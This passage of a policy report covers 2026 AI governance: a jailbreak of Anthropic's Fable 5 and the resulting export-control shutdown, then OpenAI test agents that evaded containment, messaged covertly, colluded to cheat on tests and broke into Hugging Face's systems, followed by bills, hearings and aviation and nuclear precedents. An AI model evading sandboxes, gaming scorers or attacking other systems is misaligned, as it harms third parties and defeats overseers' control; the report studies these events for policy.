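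Trump signed the order nine days before Amazon's warning, so the jailbreak cannot have prompted the order. It was a ready proposal of the kind Kingdon describes, but it gave nobody the power to withdraw a model.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected.

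On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials its researchers' report. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which its safeguards should have prevented. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the government's request.

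Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, met on Friday morning. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Officials then spoke to Amodei in three calls. Sources on both sides, most of them anonymous, gave conflicting accounts of that day to Politico, Axios and Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

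| Point in dispute | Officials' side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and he was on the phone within 75 minutes |
| What officials asked | For hours, they begged Anthropic to work with them | At 1 pm, they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| Evidence | The NSA had checked the findings | Officials gave no details of the threat |
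| Anthropic's answer | It would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | It never refused to fix anything |

Both sides agree that officials wanted Anthropic to take down Fable 5 and that the company had not done so when the order arrived. Even in the officials' account, Amodei asked for more time and information rather than refusing outright.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm.

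Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says he gave no basis for why the limits were necessary. Both reports can be right if the letter named a danger without offering evidence for it. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

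Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use an AI model remotely and nobody ships it abroad. A ban on foreign users is also an odd remedy for a weak safeguard, since an American could exploit the weakness just as easily. Officials had no law designed for the danger, so they used one written for something else, as the FDA did in 1937 when it had to pursue a poisonous medicine for misusing the word "elixir".

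### The case for the directive

Officials had a serious argument, because Anthropic itself had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards. If those safeguards failed, anyone with an account might get the abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April. Fox Business reported that officials were concerned the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities. David Sacks, a White House adviser who usually opposes AI regulation, rejected the idea that the jailbreak was simple or not serious.

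Anthropic also accepted that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours. A government that waited for that discovery would be acting too late, since it can reverse a pause but can't undo an attack on a hospital or a bank.

Officials also objected to how Anthropic had behaved. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had described the release as the first test case for the executive order. A voluntary system depends on companies cooperating when officials are worried, and officials thought Anthropic had failed to do so. One person familiar with the government's thinking blamed a "lack of seriousness" and said the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

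This argument supports a short pause while experts checked the report more strongly than it supports Lutnick's directive, which had no end date. Officials also never released any evidence that the jailbreak gave access to the model's full abilities.

### The case against it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding narrow and said the flaws the company had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It argued that no company could make a model immune to every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every model would stop nearly all new frontier model releases.

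Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported at the end of the month that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its own older Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic said it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak could get some of these probably harmless requests through without unlocking the abilities the classifiers were mainly meant to block. Anthropic believed that every jailbreak reported by then was of this minor kind.

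Anthropic was judging its own product, so an outside opinion was valuable. It gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security and co-author of the international standards on disclosing software vulnerabilities. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris said the model had done routine defensive work, and that blocking such work would make the model worse for defenders. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

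Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Her review is the best independent evidence about it, but Anthropic chose her, and she had not seen whatever the NSA told the White House.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. The letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", appeared on 14 June (SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

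AIChief's *Vets warn US ban on Anthropic’s top AI is dangerous* reports that the signatories also believed the method would work on other leading models, and that they called for "a democratic rule-making process". But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore good evidence of how much defenders valued these models, but much weaker evidence about the jailbreak.

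Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong rebuttal to the claim that this jailbreak gave attackers something new. It does not fully address concern about the next jailbreak, because the weaker models have no Mythos-level abilities to unlock. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the directive.

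### The reversal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. The Next Web (2026) reported that co-founder Tom Brown took part in the negotiations with Lutnick while Amodei kept his distance, which people close to the talks said reduced friction.

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). The letter did not mention Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)).

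Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed. It was unclear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

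A Commerce spokesman presented the two weeks of work before the partial approval as a sign of diligence. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety. European politicians mostly concluded that their countries depended too heavily on American AI. That view leads to demands for European models, which would not necessarily be safer.

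### What remained afterwards

Anthropic added a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before, and these then go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. Anthropic did block it, but this made defenders' work harder, as she had predicted. She later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

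Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

- **Pre-release testing.** Officials get expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic's staff work with the testers.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic tells officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, lets them test new safeguards, and takes part in the clearinghouse set up under the June order.
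- **Joint research.** Anthropic provides staff and computing power for work on the government's priorities.

Anthropic also promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard, and began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It said some of its commitments reflected existing work. It had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, so the incident probably expanded that relationship.

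Officials carried out the executive order more slowly and much less openly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finalised the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and who had access to it.

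| Arrangement | Who it covers | What makes companies comply | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework under the June order | Developers that volunteer | Nothing in the order | Final in August, unpublished in mid-October |
| Anthropic's commitments | Anthropic | The threat of renewed controls | Announced on 30 June, with no duty to publish results |
| Export licensing | Companies that Commerce chooses to restrict | Criminal and civil penalties | Withdrawn for both models on 30 June, but Commerce can restore it |

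None of these measures is clearly a standing regime on paper, because the framework is voluntary, the commitments bind one company, and the export power rests on a disputed reading of the law. In practice, the government had more control than this suggests. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration before release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved, although the June order had described such cooperation as voluntary.

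A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime" in the first days after the shutdown, and Conner used nearly the same term in October. The term fits how the companies behaved, but a licensing law would normally specify which products need approval, what tests they must pass and how companies can appeal. Without published rules, companies have to guess what officials will accept. A new administration could also drop the arrangement as easily as Trump replaced the 2024 policy on dangerous pathogens. It is best described as informal licensing that could become a standing regime if Congress or a published regulation gave it a firm legal basis.

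Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process. The company therefore agreed with the officials who shut down its model that the government should have such a power, but disagreed with them about how the government had used it.

### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

One explanation for the directive is that Anthropic's own warnings persuaded the government to issue it. White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb, and a senior official told Politico that they were baffled when he would not take the model down over a known security flaw. Sacks similarly said the administration was bewildered that Anthropic resisted safety requests after calling safety its highest priority. The April announcement about Mythos had also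 started the talks that led to the executive order.

The warnings almost certainly made officials more likely to believe that a failed safeguard was an emergency. They also made it harder for Anthropic to call the report minor without seeming inconsistent, even though it is consistent to believe that a model is dangerous and a particular jailbreak is not. But there were several other likely causes.

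Suspicion about China may have been one reason for the June export controls. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) gives the White House's account that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. In *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cites a source who said the June controls were partly a response to suspected access by a China-linked group. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations. Still, suspected Chinese access would explain a ban on foreign users better than the jailbreak does.

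Anthropic and the administration were also already in conflict. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the dispute and the directive were connected. Sources close to the administration also complained that Anthropic did not know how to talk to it. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against explanations based only on Anthropic's warnings or its feuds, though the Fable 5 order had set a precedent by then.

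Nobody can separate these causes using a single case, because they all favored the same outcome in the same week, and no second lab had the same jailbreak but a quieter record and better relations with the White House. The case does show that a government can force a widely used AI model off the market within a day of a report, with no known victim and no new law. One case is not enough to estimate how often a jailbreak report will have this effect, and most reports may never reach a cabinet secretary.

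Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. But Anthropic's openness was about what Mythos could do, and it was Amazon that told officials about the jailbreak. The case can't show how officials would have treated a lab that reported its own jailbreak and paused the model while it worked on a fix.

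## The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026

Three weeks after the government lifted its controls on Fable 5, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the computers of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks using software tools. The break-in was more serious than the jailbreak because it harmed another company and no human had directed it. It led to far more activity in Congress, but the main bills had not left committee by the end of November.

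### What happened and how it became known

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents got around these controls, exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel, and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model.

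Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected this to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July the company made its role public and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it knew, but it found out late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed. One OpenAI team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The staff who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

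OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and called the incident a "warning shot". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings the same day. According to their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message channel to help one another cheat on the tests, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack grew out of an effort to pass a test. In the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive for joining was to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scorer.

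The investigation was independent within narrow limits. METR took no payment, and OpenAI supplied about 1,300 records of agents' activity. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only 7 to 13 July. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the planned remedies. Unlike the NTSB, which can demand an airline's records, METR relied on what OpenAI agreed to show it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted legislators to consider compulsory investigations of serious incidents. METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

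### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The break-in seems not to have prompted the bill, although *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) called it the trigger. The copy on Lieu's website (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026) has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face said anything in public. Moran had already introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 25 June.

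Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that Lieu cited both the break-in and the White House's recent restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The June order may therefore have done more than the break-in to shape the bill, while the break-in gave its sponsors a vivid reason to introduce it that week.

The bill would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) these powers:

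- **Shutdown capability.** DHS would require companies to keep the technical means to cut off users or shut a system down.
- **Incident reports.** A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. Covered incidents include interference with a shutdown, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage.
- **Emergency orders.** After a covered incident, DHS could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. It would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
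- **Penalties.** DHS could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, and ten times as much if it ignored an emergency order.

This would be a standing regime because it would bind companies that had never had an incident, although it would not let officials approve or reject a model before release. It would also add some of the procedure that the June order lacked. DHS would have to explain each order to Congress. A company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but the request to DHS would not suspend the order. Stan objects that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. The right to go to court only partly addresses this objection, because a shutdown could do most of its damage to a company before a judge ruled.

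The bill might not cover the break-in that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began inside a test. The bill also concerns systems that companies offer to others, but the main model in the break-in was unreleased. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

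The sponsors could reply that the exception covers only tests that stay contained. The bill defines red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, as taking place in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so a company's lawyers could argue that the term includes tests that escape containment. In 1938 a House committee closed a similar gap by adding the new-drug clause to a bill drafted before the elixir deaths. As of 30 November, Lieu's bill was still awaiting committee action.

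A shutdown power would probably have made little difference in July. OpenAI could already stop its own tests, and began doing so once it understood what was happening, but it did not understand soon enough. Outside inspection of internal testing, or a duty to report early signs of escape, would address that failure more directly.

### Other bills, a hearing and two lawsuits

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a rival bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on the same day that Lieu introduced his bill. It would require transparency and independent assessments from developers that invest heavily in AI research, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

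The original text would also have barred states from adding new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lieu accepts that federal rules can replace weaker state ones but opposes a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast reported on 30 November that the new bill text had not appeared. There was thus some agreement across parties that Congress should act, but serious disagreement over what would happen to state law if it did.

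Senators took up the case in September. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI on the 10th. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports that lawmakers also seemed to be reacting to an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety that week. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. The bill would go much further than the other proposals, and the break-in was at most one reason for it.

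On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the group sought no damages but asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

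Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted companies to pay for whatever damage their systems cause. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that negligence and consumer protection laws might already apply, but that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent. He urged them to consider strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That rule might not have covered the July break-in, which injured nobody.

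The hearing also showed why agreement on the danger might not produce a law. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said companies may never report many incidents, so nobody knows how common they are.

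On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by the Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026)). The announcement came four days after the hearing, but the hearing may not have prompted it. Trump had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)), and his stated purpose was to keep America in the lead on AI (ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026)). According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group was to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies, but this does not make it a regulator.

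California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

### What existed by December 2026

| Measure | Date | What it would do | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 25 June | Create a federal framework for reporting AI incidents | Introduced in the House |
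| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Allow shutdown orders and require incident reports | In committee on 30 November |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Require transparency and independent assessments | Outline of changes published on 19 November, without new text |
| Sanders bill | Announced in September | Pause advanced AI until a regulator sets rules | Announced |
| Legal Advocates' suit | 29 September | Forbid OpenAI to enter others' systems without permission | Filed |
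| Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Lead and consult on AI policy | Announced |
| California's suit | 16 November | Hold OpenAI responsible for the attack | Filed |

None of these was a permanent regulatory regime. OpenAI itself made the most concrete changes. It delayed its frontier training runs, isolated its tests more securely and spent more on monitoring its agents. These steps may well matter more for safety than a hearing, but OpenAI can reverse them at any time.

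Judged by the five questions used for earlier cases, the break-in looks promising for reformers in some ways. There was a gap in authority. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that favours guardrails, said no law guaranteed that companies could shut down a system that escaped control (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). Several proposals were also ready, but choosing between them can delay a decision, and none was written for failures inside a company's own tests.

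Most of the blame fell on OpenAI, and both lawsuits would keep it there. But METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, which suggests that the whole industry shares responsibility. If legislators come to see the break-in as one of a series, the case for a general law becomes stronger, as it did for auditors after WorldCom. In December it was still too early to tell whether any response would last.

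The Kill Switch Act will expire if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Lieu told Bloomberg Government in November that it could pass before then, which was optimistic for a bill still in its first committee. But he is gaining influence, since House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November and will control the chamber's agenda from January.

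### Why the June order was faster

The government responded more slowly to the break-in, which harmed Hugging Face, than to the Fable 5 incident, which had no known victim. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's report. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, a bill appeared within two days and a hearing was held ten weeks later, but more than four months passed without a vote on the main bills.

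Existing authority partly explains this, but severity cannot. Lutnick could sign a letter using a disputed export power, while Lieu and Moran needed approval from a committee, both chambers of Congress and the president. There was also a product to restrict in June, whereas the main model in July had no public users, so a ban on foreign customers would have been pointless. OpenAI had also begun stopping its tests before the public knew it was involved.

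The faster response was also easier to undo, and Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days. The order also didn't specify what other companies had to do. A statute would give companies rules they could read and orders they could challenge, but it would arrive long after the incident. The two events may still have worked together, because the June order showed what an improvised shutdown looked like and the July break-in made a planned one easier to defend. The day before Lieu introduced his bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to resist talk of an American "kill switch" (quoted in Politico), which suggests the administration was more comfortable using such a power than having other countries discuss it.

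### Do warning shots work?

OpenAI's phrase "warning shot" comes from an older argument among people who worry about AI catastrophe, where it means an alarming AI incident that falls short of catastrophe. The hopeful view is that such an incident might make pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight politically possible, because governments seldom act on predictions but often act on failures they have seen. After an incident, advocates can ask legislators to prevent a recurrence, instead of asking them to restrict a profitable technology because of something that might happen.

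Campaigners for a pause in AI development reply that the public has to be persuaded before a disaster happens. They argue that people need to know what such an event would mean, recognise it when it comes, and have some idea what to do next. Otherwise people get confused, blame something else or grow used to it. If an AI system killed hospital patients, for example, the first reports might attribute the deaths to a power cut at one hospital and faulty software at another, and the public might have lost interest before anyone established the cause.

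The Hugging Face case supports part of that reply. The legislators who moved fastest already had a draft when they heard the news, much as Kingdon would predict. But their speed is weak evidence of public opinion. OpenAI also confirmed the cause within days, so misattribution was not the problem at Hugging Face. That is a much better outcome than the campaigners' hospital example would suggest.

Advocates of an immediate halt to frontier AI development went further in 2026 and proposed conditions a warning shot must meet to work. One is that the event happens at all, which they do not take for granted. The table applies their other conditions to the July break-in, and its judgements are rough.

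| Condition | The break-in |
|---|---|
| Early enough for prevention | Probably, since the harm was limited |
| Vivid | Only partly; nobody was hurt and the details are technical |
| Sudden | Yes for the public, although the behaviour had been developing since May |
| Unexpected | Probably for most people, less so for AI safety researchers |
| Clearly caused by AI | Yes |
| Creates opposition to further AI development | Partly; some senators were more worried about China |
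| A response is ready | Yes, but the sponsors disagreed |

This list of ways to fail is useful, and much of it overlaps with Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It is less useful for prediction because nobody has said how many conditions are enough or which matter most, so almost any outcome could fit. The condition about opposition also sets a particular standard of success. A law requiring companies to report escapes from testing would be a real result by aviation's standards, but it would disappoint someone who wants development to stop.

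A more pessimistic group doubts that a clear warning will come before a catastrophe. *Will there be warning shots?* is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It reasons that a system able to defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any earlier disaster would come from a weaker system, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, companies might say they need to build better AI for defence as fast as possible. The page also says people responded to earlier signs of deception and attempted escape with "a collective shrug", partly because those signs appeared in contrived laboratory settings.

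The July break-in doesn't fit that last claim well. The agents entered a real company's systems, and the response included hearings, lawsuits and bills from both parties, though no law. The page's main historical example is also out of date. It was fair to say in August 2025 that gain-of-function research continued largely unfettered despite COVID-19, but in July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for the most dangerous work. The ban took more than six years and doesn't cover private research, so the example now shows a slow and partial response instead of none.

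None of this affects the deeper argument that the most dangerous systems would give no warning. The agents in July were clumsy enough to cause an outage and leave a long written record, and a more capable system might do neither. If so, a government could learn a lot from incidents like this one and still be unprepared for the system that mattered most. That is a reason to prepare rules before the next incident, whether or not one expects it to be a warning.

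## Studies of what happens when organisations report their own failures

AI labs have disclosed too few of their own failures for anyone to measure what usually follows. In other industries, people and companies have been admitting mistakes for decades. Researchers there have studied whether candour makes an industry safer and, separately, whether it helps or hurts whoever speaks up.

### The near miss before TWA Flight 514

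On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other pilots.

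The idea of a national reporting system was older than the crash. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces it to the 1958 hearings on creating the FAA. The FAA started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and it recognised that "its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from trusting the programme, as quoted in AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. Within a year it handed the programme to NASA, which does aviation research as well as space research and has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

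Anyone involved in a flight can send in a report. Two analysts read each one within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert an organisation with the authority to fix it, without revealing who sent the report. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, destroy the original, and put selected reports in a public database.

The FAA may still find that a reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions are met:

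- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

This protects people who report near misses and small lapses. Someone in Cruise's position after its 2023 crash would get no protection, because an accident had already happened. NASA notes that air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

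In its early days the system received about 400 reports a month. It received 106,087 in 2023, and NASA said in April 2026 that it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received more than 2.3 million since it began. These totals are a poor measure of safety because they depend on how much people fly as well as how willing they are to admit mistakes. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed a 52% increase over 2020 as a good sign, but the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, and the 2023 total was slightly below the 107,879 reports of 2019.

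Many of the resulting fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. But NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard, and the years of unheeded warnings before the Potomac collision show that collecting information is not enough. Money has also limited the system. InvestigateWest reported that its funding had been flat since 1997 and that staff fully processed only about 20% of reports.

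Nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". In 2004 the government's auditors found that neither agency had a formal national programme for evaluating it, according to *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), a study of companies that report their own violations. But fifty years of ASRS show that large numbers of people will report their own mistakes when the recipient cannot punish them and the regulator has promised leniency in writing.

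### Three Mile Island and the nuclear institute

The nuclear industry similarly failed to share a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, urged the company to send operators new instructions. It had not done so by 28 March 1979, when the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they also cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

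A presidential commission under John Kemeny recommended in October 1979 that the nuclear industry set and police its own standards of excellence. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams from the institute, including staff borrowed from other plants, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. Plants also report equipment failures and operators' errors to the institute, which tells its other members what to check.

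The institute cannot fine a utility or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from peers. Chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare with others. A poor grade from the institute can also raise a utility's premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that utilities accepted this because another serious accident at any plant could threaten them all.

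The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of this pressure. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then took his criticism to the utility's board, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the NRC had shut the plant, which the institute had no power to do.

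The institute is a standing regime by this report's definition, because its members accept continuing inspection whether or not they have had an accident. But the utilities still faced further government regulation, because the NRC also tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island.

Critics most often object that the institute keeps its plant reports and grades secret. Its defenders say that staff speak more freely, and inspectors grade more harshly, when the results are private. But people living near a plant cannot find out how it scored, and outsiders cannot check whether the institute is strict. A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader sued to obtain reports that the institute had voluntarily given to the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because publication might make companies less willing to share such information.

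Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s. The institute probably helped, but stricter federal rules, better equipment and more experienced operators could also explain the improvement. But in 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Inspectors from both the NRC and the institute had missed the damage as it developed over several years.

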